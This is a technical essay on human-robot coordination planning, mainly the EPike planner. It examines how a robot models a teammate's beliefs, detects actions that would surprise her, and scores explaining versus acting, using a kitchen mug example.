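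Psychology offers some guidance on how people revise their beliefs by default. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) asked 62 people to explain everyday contradictions. One problem paired the general rule that worried people find it hard to concentrate with a worried person who had no such difficulty. Of the classifiable explanations, 83% implied changing the general rule, for instance because some people cope well with worry, and 17% implied that the particular fact was wrong.

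In another experiment, 60 people saw the rules broken down into specific instances and chose which statements to keep, discard or alter. They often changed more than they had to. In the two kinds of problem that one change could have resolved, they made an average of 2.14 and 2.87 changes.

These were written puzzles designed so that people would accept the contradicting information, so the results may not predict what a busy cook does. They still point to a weakness in EPike's model. In the mug case, the person believes the particular fact that the mug is unusable and the general rule that the robot doesn't pick up containers it considers useless. When the robot picks up the mug, the person has to revise one of these beliefs. Someone who followed the participants' tendency would keep the fact and qualify the rule, concluding that the robot doesn't pick up useless mugs *unless it is clearing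 the counter*. EPike cannot represent that conclusion because it builds the general rule into the precondition of every physical step.

The effect of an error in the ranking depends on where it is. If the robot has the top of the ranking wrong, it misjudges what its teammate believes now. It may explain something she already knows, or fail to explain an action that will surprise her. Her actions may well reveal this kind of error.

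An error lower in the ranking stays hidden for longer. Suppose the person ranks a third world above World 1, and in this third world the mug is unusable but the robot wrongly believes it is usable. The robot's picking up the mug does not rule out this world, because there, as in World 1, the robot believes the step is feasible. This is now her top-ranked world, so she thinks the robot has made a mistake. She also believes the task has failed, because this world contains both the constraint that rules out the mug and the record that the robot has chosen it. A robot whose model lacks this third world expects her to start making coffee.

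An explanation would not have helped, because in the third world, too, the robot sincerely believes that the mug is usable. This is how the model represents a listener who does not trust the speaker. The robot would need to offer other evidence, for example by showing her the mended handle.

The robot can represent some of its uncertainty about what the person believes by including two copies of World 1. In one copy the person ranks World 2 higher, and in the other she already knows the truth. The robot treats the two copies as equally plausible. Zhang and Williams do the same in their second drink case, where the robot does not know which drink the person has chosen. This method covers only possibilities that the designer thought of. If the person does something that no world in the model permits, the robot rules out every world and has no usable prediction.

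### Other ways to represent a teammate's beliefs

Other planners need no ranking, but most of them specify less about fallback beliefs as a result. In Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the robot compares its own planning model with a single model of what the human thinks the robot's model is. This second model includes the available actions, their costs, the starting situation and the goal, so it can capture disagreements that EPike's constraints on choices do not, such as a mistaken idea of what the robot is trying to achieve. In the mug case, it would contain an unusable mug and a reachable glass, and it would correctly predict that the person expects the robot to fetch the glass. The approach also specifies how her model changes when the robot tells her about a difference, but not what she would conclude from seeing the robot pick up the mug without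 explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues also consider a robot that is unsure what the human thinks. In one example, a robot surveying a disaster site is unsure about four points in its commander's model, so there are sixteen possible models. Each uncertain point can have a probability, and the robot can ask questions to narrow the set. The sixteen models are the robot's guesses about what the commander believes now, whereas a plausibility ranking orders the alternatives she would turn to if she found that her current beliefs were wrong.

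A planner can instead keep a list of nested beliefs, as Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith do in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (2022). Each entry is a basic fact preceded by any combination of "not" and "agent *i* believes that", up to a fixed depth. Some of their test problems go five levels deep, with Alice reasoning about what Mary thinks Charlie thinks Rose thinks Bob believes. The software turns each entry into an ordinary yes-or-no fact, so a standard planner can do the search.

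For the mug case, the list would contain the person's belief that the mug is unusable and her belief that the robot believes this too. It would not include what she would believe instead if she revised either one. The designer has to write into the effects of "pick up the mug" that she comes to believe the mug is usable, and do the same for every other action that might surprise her. In a plausibility model, the designer writes one ranking and derives the revisions from it.

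Probabilities can express both a person's fallback beliefs and how firmly she holds her present ones. Suppose she gives World 2 a 90% chance and World 1 a 10% chance, and the robot is certain to pick up the mug in World 1. If she thinks that in World 2, where the mug is useless, the robot would pick it up by mistake 5% of the time, then seeing it do so raises her probability for World 1 to about 69%. If she thinks it would make that mistake 20% of the time, the figure is only about 36% and she still thinks the mug is probably unusable, but a ranking cannot distinguish these two cases.

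Using probabilities requires someone to supply more numbers, both for the worlds and for how likely each action is in each world. The original problem also returns if she gives World 1 a probability of zero, because no observation can then raise it by the ordinary rule. *Interpreting an action from what we perceive and what we expect* combines probabilities with a logic of belief revision, so it can express both whether something would surprise an agent and how much. Zhang's team coordinator, TARS, also uses probabilities, but for its own uncertainty about the team's mental state.

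## Checking whether a planned action would surprise

The robot can use its model of the person to check a step for surprise before taking it. Zhang and Williams define implicit belief revision by its result: an unexpected physical action or intent announcement moves a world that someone had ranked lower to the top of their ranking. Combined with the way EPike updates its model, the definition gives a short test:

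1. Find the person's top-ranked worlds, which determine what she believes now.
2. Remove every world in which the robot would not believe the planned step feasible.
3. See whether any of her top-ranked worlds remain. If so, the step does not surprise her. If not, a lower-ranked world has to take their place, and the step causes an implicit belief revision.

Only the top-ranked worlds matter because an update removes worlds but leaves the others in order. If one of them survives, it stays at the top. She may have learned something, but she has nothing to take back. In symbols, if *pre* is the precondition of the step, it surprises person *h* at world *w* if and only if

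minₕ(ccₕ(*w*)) ∩ [*pre*] = ∅

This is the same as Bₕ¬*pre*, which means she believes that the robot does not consider the step feasible. If the robot is unsure what she believes, it has to repeat the test at each world it considers possible, because her top-ranked worlds may differ depending on which of those worlds is the actual one.

The test therefore separates revisions from expansions. In *Belief Revision and Incongruity*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Prade (2023) apply the same distinction to jokes. They argue that a punchline has to make the listener revise what she believed.

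They also distinguish learning something about an unchanging world from learning that the world has changed. A robot's action usually involves both. When the robot picks up the mug, the person learns that it considers the mug usable, and she also sees that the mug is no longer on the shelf. Comparing her beliefs before and after the action would therefore show a change every time the robot moved anything. The promotion test avoids this because it checks only the precondition. EPike adds the record of the step to every surviving world, so the record cannot change their order.

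### The test in the mug case

In the mug case, picking up the mug eliminates World 2, the person's only top-ranked world. World 1 takes its place, so the step counts as surprising.

Announcing "I want us to use the mug" has the same effect. Fetching the glass would pass the test, but the glass is actually out of reach, so the robot has no useful physical step that the person expects.

Waiting never counts as surprising, even if the person is standing at the fridge wondering why the robot hasn't fetched the glass, because the definition covers only physical actions and intent announcements. Questions don't count either, although "what do you think is wrong with that mug?" would probably make her suspect that she had missed something.

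The robot can also apply the test to itself. Suppose it thinks its partner believes the mug is unusable, but keeps a lower-ranked copy of World 1 in which she already knows the mug is fine. If she starts making coffee, the robot has to promote that copy. Zhang and Williams note that such revisions can still happen during a task, since the robot does not control what its partner does.

If she does something that no world in the model allows, there is no world left to promote. A program that searched for a promoted world would then report no surprise, even though no event could be more surprising. The formula above gives the right answer, because the empty set has nothing in common with any other set. This problem cannot arise when the robot tests its own next step, because the person's set of possible worlds always includes the one the robot takes to be actual, and that world allows the step.

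### A step can be unsurprising and dangerous

The test detects no problem in the original drink task, where the person does not know the matching rule. The robot could pick up the mug whether or not the rule holds, so the test eliminates neither possibility. But EPike models people as choosing at random among the steps that look best to them, so it calculates an even chance that the person will take the juice and make the task fail.

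In the mug case, she believes in a constraint that does not exist, so the robot can do something she had ruled out. In the original case, she is unaware of a real constraint. Nothing the robot does looks impossible to her, but she may try something impossible herself. A planner that checked only for surprise would catch the false constraint but overlook the one she doesn't know about. EPike checks for unknown constraints separately, by simulating what she is likely to do next.

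Drivers are often surprised by things that pose no danger. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, studied surprising driving for Waymo, the self-driving car company. They point out that a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road may surprise a driver without affecting what she should do, and that a cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car does not cause a conflict. They suggest counting an event as a traffic conflict only if it involves both closeness and surprise, and ignoring surprises that could not affect the driver's current task. EPike has no such filter and treats a surprising step the same way whether or not the person has anything left to do.

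### When the observer has no opinion

Bolander and Grosinger define a surprising action as one that an observer does not believe can be carried out. More exactly, an action is unsurprising if, in all of the observer's top-ranked worlds, it could happen in a way that she considers most plausible. In their example, Hanna wrongly believes that a box is locked, so she is surprised to see someone open it. If she instead believes that a locked box is unlocked, she may try to open it and fail.

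Whether an action counts as surprising depends heavily on what the designer writes into its precondition. Bolander and Grosinger use plain facts, such as the box being unlocked. If the precondition for picking up the mug were only that the gripper can lift it, the mug case would contain no surprise, since a robot can lift a mug with a broken handle. EPike marks the step as surprising because its precondition includes the robot's judgement that the step fits a workable plan. A fair comparison of the two definitions must use the same precondition for both. When both use EPike's precondition, they agree about the mug case and the original drink task.

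The promotion test and Bolander and Grosinger's definition give different results when the observer is undecided. Suppose the person remembers that somebody broke a mug last week but not whether it was this one, so she ranks World 1 and World 2 as equally plausible. The robot then picks up the mug. The promotion test removes World 2, but World 1 was already at the top, so the step causes no implicit belief revision. Bolander and Grosinger's definition still classifies the step as surprising, because one of her top-ranked worlds does not allow it.

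Zhang and Williams count a step as surprising only if the human believes that the robot would not consider it feasible. Bolander and Grosinger also count a step as surprising if she has no belief about whether the robot would consider it feasible.

The narrower definition is closer to what people usually mean by surprise. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a car driving down the highway with its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to turn the signal off, and neither would surprise anyone. They also cite an experiment by Macedo and colleagues (2004), in which people reported no surprise when the most expected of several outcomes occurred. When two outcomes tie, both count as most expected.

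The broader definition could still be useful in a task where hesitation causes problems. An undecided person may have guessed wrong and started on the juice, and a planner using the broader definition would have warned her. But it would also interrupt her more often, whenever she was merely unsure that a step was feasible.

### What she expects and what she will believe

Bolander and Grosinger need the definition of a surprising action because they want a robot to reason about what a person expects of the future, and surprising actions complicate that reasoning. They do not penalize such actions.

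The robot works out what Hanna expects by looking at the most plausible of the worlds she cannot tell apart before the action. It works out what she will believe afterwards in the same way, but considers only the worlds she will still be unable to tell apart.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that she thinks is biased towards heads, so she expects heads. If the coin lands under a dice cup, she still believes it is heads afterwards, because she has seen nothing new. If it lands in the open and shows tails, she knows it is tails. Bolander and Grosinger call this a false expectation, meaning one that turns out not to hold.

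The toss is not a surprising action by their definition, because Hanna knew that somebody could toss the coin and that it could land heads. Only the outcome goes against her expectation. A designer who wants to predict surprise at outcomes, such as a robot dropping a glass it usually holds securely, has to test the action and also compare what the observer expected with what they later believe. EPike's physical steps have no chance outcomes, so this kind of surprise does not arise in its model.

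The distinction also helps designers avoid the programming mistake of predicting the person's reaction from what she *currently* believes would follow if the robot picked up the mug. In her top-ranked world the robot would never do that, so any claim about what would follow is trivially true. Bolander and Grosinger prove that, starting from a model of the present situation, a robot can work out her expectations from her current beliefs if the action is possible and does not surprise her. They show by example that this method can fail for surprising actions. The safe procedure, which EPike follows, is to apply the action to the whole model, including the lower-ranked worlds, and then check what she believes.

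### Explanations fail the test too

When a planner explains in order to avoid surprise, the explanation can itself be a surprising action under Bolander and Grosinger's definition. In one of their examples, Hanna believes that a dispenser contains sugar, and Rob, the robot, tells her that it contains salt. Rob could not sincerely say this if she were right, so his announcement counts as surprising even though its purpose is to correct her mistake.

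The explanation in the mug case also promotes World 1, as picking up the mug does. If EPike penalized every action that promoted a lower-ranked world, it would penalize the explanation too. The robot would score zero whether it acted, announced its intention or explained, so it would have to stand by while the person reached for the juice.

Zhang and Williams avoid this by applying the penalty only to implicit belief revision. They do not argue for the exemption, and the logic of promotion does not justify it, since the person goes through the same change of mind in each case.

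The best reason to explain first is probably that an explanation doesn't commit the team to anything. Picking up the mug or announcing an intention to use it adds a constraint to every remaining world, so the team can no longer choose the glass. This shared effect would also justify grouping intent announcements with physical actions, although they are speech. If the robot explains first and the person replies that the mug has a crack on the far side, the robot has lost only a few seconds. The explanation also identifies the disputed constraint, so the person has less to work out.

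Neither reason shows that explanations have no drawbacks. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Prade argue that a good punchline surprises the listener and also makes sense of what came before it. A good explanation should do the same, but "the mug is usable" may leave her wondering how a mug with no handle became usable overnight. "Someone mended the handle" would answer that question. EPike deducts the same amount for every explanation, so it doesn't favor the less puzzling one.

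The two systems also differ in how easily an explanation can be retracted. Bolander and Grosinger use *soft* announcements, which lower the rank of the worlds they contradict but do not remove them, so Hanna can return to her belief about the sugar if Rob turns out to be wrong. EPike removes the worlds that fail the precondition. In the two-world mug model, if the robot explains that the mug is usable and then notices a crack, no remaining world allows it to report the crack. To let the robot retract an explanation, a designer needs to include further worlds from the start, such as one in which the robot is mistaken about the mug.

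### A list of expected next steps

Both definitions of surprise depend on feasibility, so neither covers actions that are possible but odd. If the robot can use either container, taking the mug is unsurprising under both definitions, even if the robot has taken the glass every day for a year. The same applies to the robot that opens the dishwasher before collecting the cups, because the user knows it can open the dishwasher but expects it to go to the table first.

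Wang and colleagues, whose kitchen survey linked surprise to the wish for an explanation, propose a detector that needs much less computation and can catch such cases. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions people expect to come next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it. The list can start empty, in which case the robot explains everything once, or the designer can fill it with common pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep a separate list for each user, since someone who asked it to clean the kitchen will know why it is heading there and someone else may not.

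The detector needs only a table of pairs, with no worlds, rankings or nested beliefs. But it would miss the mug case. The robot has probably walked to the counter and picked up a mug many times, so that pair is in the table. The action is surprising today because the person thinks this mug is unusable, and the table contains nothing about her beliefs. The detector would also prompt an explanation for a harmless new sequence that anyone could understand immediately.

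It also assumes that an action needs explaining only once. If the robot once explained that it was going to the dishwasher first because the door was closed, it will not explain the next time it goes there first, even if the reason is entirely different. The user may also have forgotten the first explanation or been out of the room when the robot gave it.

The published algorithm compares consecutive steps only within a single plan, so it never compares the first step of a new plan with the robot's previous action. A sudden change of plan is one of the most likely causes of surprise, so an implementation should have the robot remember its last action across plans. The algorithm also adds steps to the list when the robot adopts a plan, before it has carried them out. If the robot then abandons the plan, it will treat steps as familiar even though nobody has seen them or heard them explained.

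Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason, a platform for programming software agents, using a predefined list of expected behaviour. They did not test with users whether the detector identifies the actions people find surprising. The detector and the promotion test miss different cases, so a planner could reasonably run both.

### Measuring the degree of surprise

All of these tests give a yes or no, but people can be slightly or extremely surprised. One way to measure how surprised someone is without using probabilities is by how much her beliefs have to change. *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) discusses measures based on the distance between what someone believed and the possibilities that remain after she learns something new. If distance is the number of facts that change, the distance from World 2 to World 1 is two, because the person changes her mind about both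 the mug and the glass. If the model also contained a world in which both were available, its distance from World 2 would be one. The weakness of this count is that it gives every fact the same weight, however firmly she believed it or however much depends on it.

If the robot has probabilities, it can choose from several measures. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues compare five, two of which they devised themselves:

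- *Surprisal* is high when the observed event was improbable.
- The *Macedo formula* uses the difference in probability between the event and the most likely alternative. Of the formulas that Macedo and colleagues tried, it best matched people's own reports of surprise.
- *Residual Information* uses the ratio of those two probabilities.
- *Bayesian surprise* measures how much the observer's whole set of beliefs changes.
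- *Antithesis* counts only increases in the probability of things that she had considered unlikely.

The earlier probabilities for the mug case show how the measures differ: 90% for World 2, 10% for World 1, and a 5% chance in World 2 that the robot takes the mug by mistake instead of the glass. For comparison, in the tied case she gives each world a 50% chance and the robot makes no mistakes. Here P is a probability before the action and P′ is a probability after it. The results, in bits, are:

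| Measure | Formula | Robot takes the mug | Robot takes the glass | Tied case: robot takes the mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −log₂ P(*x*) | 2.79 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Macedo formula | log₂(1 + max P − P(*x*)) | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual Information | log₂(max P / P(*x*)) | 2.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian surprise | Σ P′(*w*) log₂(P′(*w*) / P(*w*)) | 1.44 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Antithesis | The same sum, over unlikely worlds that became likelier | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |

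Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are above zero even when the robot does what the person expected and takes the glass. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed their measures to avoid this, because an observer can gain information without being surprised. The mug is unsurprising in the tied case under their measures, as it is for Zhang and Williams.

Antithesis is the numerical measure closest to the promotion test, but it does not require the unlikely world to become the most likely one. If the robot's error rate is 20%, the person still thinks the mug is probably unusable after seeing the robot take it. The unlikely world is not promoted, yet Antithesis is 0.66 bits, which seems to describe someone who is puzzled but unconvinced.

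A surprise can also show up in the numbers but not in the ranking. Suppose the person considers ten worlds equally plausible, and the robot would take the mug in one of them and the glass in the other nine. If the robot takes the mug, no world moves up the ranking, because the one that remains was already tied for the top. But she had good reason to expect the glass, and the Residual Information for the robot's choice is 3.17 bits.

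The probabilities are hard to obtain. Waymo's researchers used a model that had learned from real traffic to predict where vehicles would go next. They tested all the measures except the Macedo formula, four in total, on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a turn. They checked for peaks at the right moments but did not ask drivers how surprised they were. Their model also predicts what a typical road user would expect, given what the Waymo car's sensors have recorded. A kitchen robot has to predict how surprised one particular person will be when she is wrong about a particular mug, and it cannot learn of her mistake from general data about how robots fetch mugs.

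Even with good probabilities, the designer has to decide how many bits of surprise warrant an explanation, and the same number of bits can describe very different experiences. *Why do we feel surprise?*, from the Italian cognitive science institute ISTC-CNR, distinguishes an ordinary mismatch with expectation from astonishment, which overturns beliefs a person has long relied on. An innocent person arrested at home did not expect the police, and also loses the belief that honest people do not get arrested. In the kitchen, a person who sees the robot pick up a mended mug changes her mind about one mug. If she was sure that juice needs a glass and sees the robot pour it into a mug, she may start to doubt a rule she uses for every drink. All five measures give these two events the same score if their probabilities are the same.

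## Scoring actions so that the agent explains first

EPike gives a score of zero to any physical action or announcement that fails the promotion test. The effect of that zero depends on the scores of the robot's other options.

Each option's score lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what the robot predicts will happen next. Even in the drink task, the robot can pick up a container, wait, ask, announce or explain. The person can then respond in several ways, and each response leads to further choices. A longer task soon has too many sequences for the robot to examine them all.

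### Searching part of the tree

EPike therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that examines only the more useful sequences. The present situation is the root of the tree, each option is a branch, and each later situation is a node with branches of its own. The program builds the tree gradually. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) outlines one round of the method in four steps:

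1. *Selection:* start at the root and follow branches until reaching a node with an option that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion:* add one such option as a new node.
3. *Play-out:* continue from there with random or partly random moves until the sequence ends.
4. *Backpropagation:* carry the result back up the path and update every node along it.

During selection, the program has to divide its effort between options that have gone well and options it has hardly tried. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the method's applications, describes a popular rule for this called UCB1. In its usual form, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

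W(*s*,*a*) / N(*s*,*a*) + C √(ln N(*s*) / N(*s*,*a*))

N(*s*) is the number of visits to situation *s*, N(*s*,*a*) is how many of those visits tried option *a*, and W(*s*,*a*) is how many of those tries ended well. The first term is the option's success rate. The second term is larger for options tried less often, and the constant C sets its weight. If C is √2 and the two options have succeeded in 12 of 16 tries and 2 of 4 tries, their values are 1.36 and 1.72, so the program tries the second option next despite its lower success rate.

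Zhang and Williams set C to 4 when EPike searches for its next action, which makes it explore more widely. Their play-outs contain only physical steps, and each simulated agent picks at random among the steps it believes are feasible. If everyone actually shares the same knowledge of the plans, these play-outs never fail.

The search looks only three physical steps ahead. A sequence scores 0 if the task fails, and 1 if the task succeeds or three physical steps pass without failure. A score of 1 therefore does not guarantee a finished task, and EPike cannot detect a mistake that would cause failure only at the fourth step. It searches again after each action, so it may detect the problem one step later, if the robot has not committed to a course of action by then.

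### What EPike checks before it searches

Whenever the robot observes an action, whether its own or the person's, EPike updates its model and goes through four checks in order:

1. If the robot believes the task has failed, it explains the failure, unless it believes the person already knows.
2. If it is unsure whether the task has failed, it looks for a question that would settle the matter.
3. If it believes the task has succeeded, it says so, unless it believes the person already knows.
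4. If none of these applies, it searches for the next action.

For example, if the person takes the juice while the glass is out of reach, the robot explains the failure at the first check. When the robot asks a question, it waits for the answer and treats it as an explanation from the person.

The first three checks also use tree search, but they consider only things the robot might say. The full search considers physical steps, waiting and speech. To keep the tree small, it leaves out the person's questions and intent announcements, but it still allows her to explain things.

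The search can also end with no action. EPike then waits until it observes another action, so if the person is waiting too, nothing prompts a new search. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) shows how two sensible agents can end up waiting for each other. In its example, either agent could finish the task with a single step, but each agent's plan leaves that step to the other. Either plan would work if both agents followed it, but each follows its own, so neither acts. EPike reduces this risk by preferring to act when acting and waiting have the same score.

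### Taking the teammate's viewpoint

To predict the person's response, EPike has to consider her options as she sees them. Zhang and Williams took this idea from earlier work on coordination without an agreed plan. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues explain it in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) with the example of Anne, who is going on holiday and wants her friend Bob to be able to use her apartment.

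In Anne's first plan, she puts the key under the doormat, and Bob takes it and opens the door. Every step is possible, but Bob doesn't know where the key is, so Anne can't expect him to look there. In a better plan, she also calls Bob to tell him where it is. She doesn't have to tell him to pick up the key and unlock the door, because he can work that out himself.

Anne finds the flaw in her first plan by switching to Bob's viewpoint, which Engesser and colleagues call a perspective shift. She is certain that Bob will find the key if he reaches under the mat, but he considers two worlds possible, and in one of them the key isn't there. Their planner relies on a teammate's step only if that teammate would know that it leads to the goal.

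Their model represents what agents know, and nobody can know something false. Bob might therefore not know where the key is, but he could not wrongly believe that it is in a flowerpot. EPike has to predict what a mistaken teammate will do, so it gives each of her possible actions two scores. The subjective score is how good the action looks to her, and EPike uses it to predict what she will choose. The objective score is how well the action would turn out from the viewpoint of whoever is predicting her behaviour, and EPike uses it to judge the result.

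In the mug case, the person expects the robot to fetch the glass, so taking the juice has a subjective score of 1. Its objective score is 0, because the glass is out of reach.

### Four types of node

EPike's tree has four types of node, each with its own way of calculating a score:

| Node | What it represents | How EPike scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Root decision node | The robot's choice now | The highest score among its options |
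| Split node | The possible worlds after an action | The lowest score among those worlds, multiplied by the action's penalty factor |
| Predict node | One of those worlds, where either agent may act next | The expected result of the next action, whoever takes it |
| Decision node | One agent's choice in that world | The average objective score of the actions that look best to that agent |

The lowest score matters when the robot is unsure what the person believes. Suppose it doesn't know whether she has noticed that someone mended the mug, so its model contains two equally plausible versions of World 1. If the robot waits, she takes the juice in the version where she hasn't noticed, which scores 0, and the coffee in the version where she has, which scores 1. The split node takes the lower score, 0, rather than the average, 0.5. Explaining succeeds in both versions, so the robot explains,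 even though she may already know.

Zhang and Williams compare this worst-case rule to the approach in *Epistemic Multi-agent Planning Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Reifsteck, Engesser and colleagues, 2019), which tested a related planner on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have different information. The planner could handle games with up to eight cards.

EPike's root includes only the worlds that the robot finds most plausible. If the robot thinks it even slightly more plausible that the person has noticed the repair than that she hasn't, the search leaves out the worlds in which she hasn't. Taking the mug then scores 1, and the robot takes it without explaining. A designer who wants the robot to guard against a possible misunderstanding has to rank that misunderstanding as plausible as the robot's best guess.

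EPike models an agent at a decision node as choosing only among the actions with the highest subjective score, each with equal probability. An agent that sees a physical step with a perfect score of 1 does not consider waiting. If nothing scores above 0, the agent does nothing. The simulated person is therefore quick to act, whereas a real cook might watch the robot for a while before touching the juice.

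### Who acts first

At a predict node, either partner may act next, and the result can depend on who is quicker. If P*ₐ*(wait) is the probability that agent *a* waits and E*ₐ* is the score of that agent's decision node, the score of the predict node is

(1 − ∏*ₐ* P*ₐ*(wait)) × (Σ*ₐ* E*ₐ* / Σ*ₐ* (1 − P*ₐ*(wait)))

The first part is the probability that either agent acts. The second is the expected result of the first action, assuming that an agent's chance of going first is proportional to its probability of acting rather than waiting. Waiting has an objective score of 0 in E*ₐ* because it does not advance the task. If both agents are certain to wait, the node scores 0.

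The formula makes a difference in the original drink task, where the person doesn't know the matching rule. Suppose the task requires the container first, so the robot cannot wait to see which drink she takes. If it picks up the mug without explaining, she has an even chance of choosing the right drink, so her choosing then would score 0.5. If the robot explained the matching rule before she moved, that would score 0.9. Neither agent would wait, so her decision node scores the average, (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7.

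The score is 0.9 if the robot explains before picking up the mug, so EPike explains first. The zero does not affect this decision, because the mug would not surprise her.

The formula doesn't account for how long anything takes, so it gives the robot's explanation and the person's next step an equal chance of coming first. In a real kitchen, the robot could probably say "juice needs a glass" before the person reached the fridge.

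### The penalty factors

After finding the lowest score at a split node, EPike multiplies it by a factor that depends on the action:

| Action | Factor |
|---|---|
| Physical step or waiting | 1 |
| Explanation or question | 0.9 |
| Intent announcement | 0.85 |
| Physical step or announcement that causes implicit belief revision | 0 |

Zhang and Williams say the factors for communication may change with the application. They do not derive 0.9 or 0.85 from data about how much people mind being interrupted, nor do they say why an announcement should be penalized more than an explanation. Because of this larger penalty, the robot explains when an explanation and an announcement would work equally well.

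The factors multiply along a sequence. If the robot needs two explanations and nothing else lowers the score, the sequence scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The factors also save computing time. EPike considers physical steps first, then waiting, then communication. No explanation can score more than 0.9, so once EPike has found a physical step that scores higher, it doesn't need to consider communication.

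### Scoring the mug case

The following table shows illustrative scores for the mug case, which were calculated by hand from the published rules and are not output from EPike. The second column is the original case, in which the glass is out of reach. The third is a variant in which the glass is in reach in both worlds, so the person is wrong only about the mug.

| Robot's option | Glass out of reach | Glass in reach |
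|---|---|---|
| Take the mug | 0 | 0 |
| Announce that it wants to use the mug | 0 | 0 |
| Take the glass | Not possible | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Explain that the mug is usable | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the original case, taking the mug would lead to success and score 1, but it depends on an implicit belief revision, so EPike multiplies the score by 0. An announcement would otherwise score 0.85, but it gets 0 for the same reason.

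If the robot waits, only the person can act next. Juice looks perfect to her, so she takes it immediately and the task fails. Waiting therefore scores 0 as well.

An explanation rules out World 2, so she knows they need the mug and coffee. Whether the robot takes the mug first or she takes the coffee first, the other agent can complete the pairing. The predict node scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and the penalty for explaining reduces this to 0.9. Explaining is the only option with a score above 0, so the robot explains.

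EPike then observes the robot's own explanation and searches again. Because the person now believes that the robot considers the mug usable, taking it is no longer surprising and scores 1, so the robot picks it up.

In the variant, the robot can take the glass, as the person expects, and she pours the juice. Waiting also scores 1, because she would take the juice and the robot could then fetch the glass. The robot prefers to act when scores are tied, so it takes the glass immediately and says nothing.

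She still thinks the mug is unusable. EPike's score doesn't increase for correcting a belief that doesn't affect the task, even if she might later throw the mug away.

### What the zero does

In the original mug case, the robot explains first only because taking the mug without explaining scores zero. Otherwise, taking the mug would score 1 and explaining 0.9, so the robot would take it without explaining. Surprise doesn't slow the simulated person down, so Zhang and Williams had to add a separate rule to penalize it.

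Replacing the zero with an adjustable factor *s* shows how strong the rule is. Suppose a surprising step would otherwise lead to success, and the robot would need *n* explanations to make it unsurprising. It may need several because EPike's explanations each concern whether one particular constraint is part of the task. Suppose also that the person is waiting for the robot, so she does nothing between explanations. Explaining everything first then scores 0.9*ⁿ*, while acting without explanation scores *s*. The robot acts without explanation when

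*s* > 0.9*ⁿ*, or equivalently *n* > ln *s* / ln 0.9

With *s* at 0.5, six explanations score 0.53, so the robot still explains first. Seven score 0.48, so it acts without explaining. In the mug case, which needs only one explanation, the robot explains first for any value of *s* below 0.9, just as it does when *s* is zero.

The threshold falls sharply if the person is free to act between explanations and would take the wrong drink until she has heard the last one. After each explanation except the last, either the robot could give the next one or she could take the wrong drink, so the formula for who acts first halves the score. Two explanations then score 0.9 × (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.405, already below 0.5. In general, *n* explanations score 0.9*ⁿ* / 2*ⁿ*⁻¹.

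| Factor *s* for a surprising action | Explanations needed before the robot acts without them, if the person waits | The same, if she may make the mistake in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 7 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Even a factor of 0.01 leaves some point at which the robot stops talking and acts, whereas a factor of zero leaves none. A zero factor also makes the communication penalty irrelevant to the choice between explaining and surprising. If a designer lowered the factor for explanations from 0.9 to 0.1 because the kitchen was noisy, the robot would still explain in the mug case. The penalty would affect only choices between speaking and some unsurprising alternative, such as risking the silent pick-up in the original drink task.

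EPike never chooses an action that scores 0, so the rule has no exceptions within the search. In practice, the robot can still surprise the person when it is wrong about what she believes.

Under this rule, the robot may end up doing nothing. Suppose the person would not believe the explanation and would conclude that the robot was mistaken about the mug. She would still refuse to make coffee, so explaining scores 0, as do the other options, and the robot stands by while she pours the juice.

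But removing the zero would not save that drink, because a person who thinks the robot is wrong when it says the mug is usable will also think it is wrong when it picks the mug up.

EPike's rule requires the robot to make its action predictable but does not require the person to agree with it, so an explanation she doesn't believe can still be useful if the robot can finish the task without her. Once the robot has said that it considers the mug usable, she is no longer surprised to see it take the mug, even if she thinks it is making a mistake, so the pick-up does not score zero. If she had already made the coffee and only the mug was missing, the robot could explain, take the mug and complete the task with a score of 0.9.

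A different problem arises when the robot cannot express its reason for an action. EPike can explain that the glass is ruled out, but not that picking up the mug first will save thirty seconds. If an action is surprising and none of the available explanations would change that, EPike will never take it.

Scoring a surprising action as zero also removes information that would help the robot recover. Zhang and Williams suggest that if EPike has waited a long time, it could take the next best action. But a surprising action that would succeed has the same score as one bound to fail, so the scores do not identify the next best action. A designer who wants this fallback should keep each action's score from before the surprise penalty as well as the final score.

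The strict rule is reasonable for an ordinary kitchen task, because saying "someone mended the mug" takes a couple of seconds and nothing gets worse in the meantime. The case for zero weakens as explanations become longer or more frequent, and it fails when the robot has no time to speak.

### When there is no time to explain

The pan fire is such a case. Suppose the robot has the lid beside it, but the cook thinks the lid is in another room, so the robot can't cover the pan. Covering the pan immediately scores 0, while first explaining where the lid is and then covering the pan scores 0.9, so EPike would explain first even though the pan is on fire.

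Explaining first has no drawback in the model. Explanations take no time, and the situation changes only when an agent acts, so the fire cannot spread while the robot is talking.

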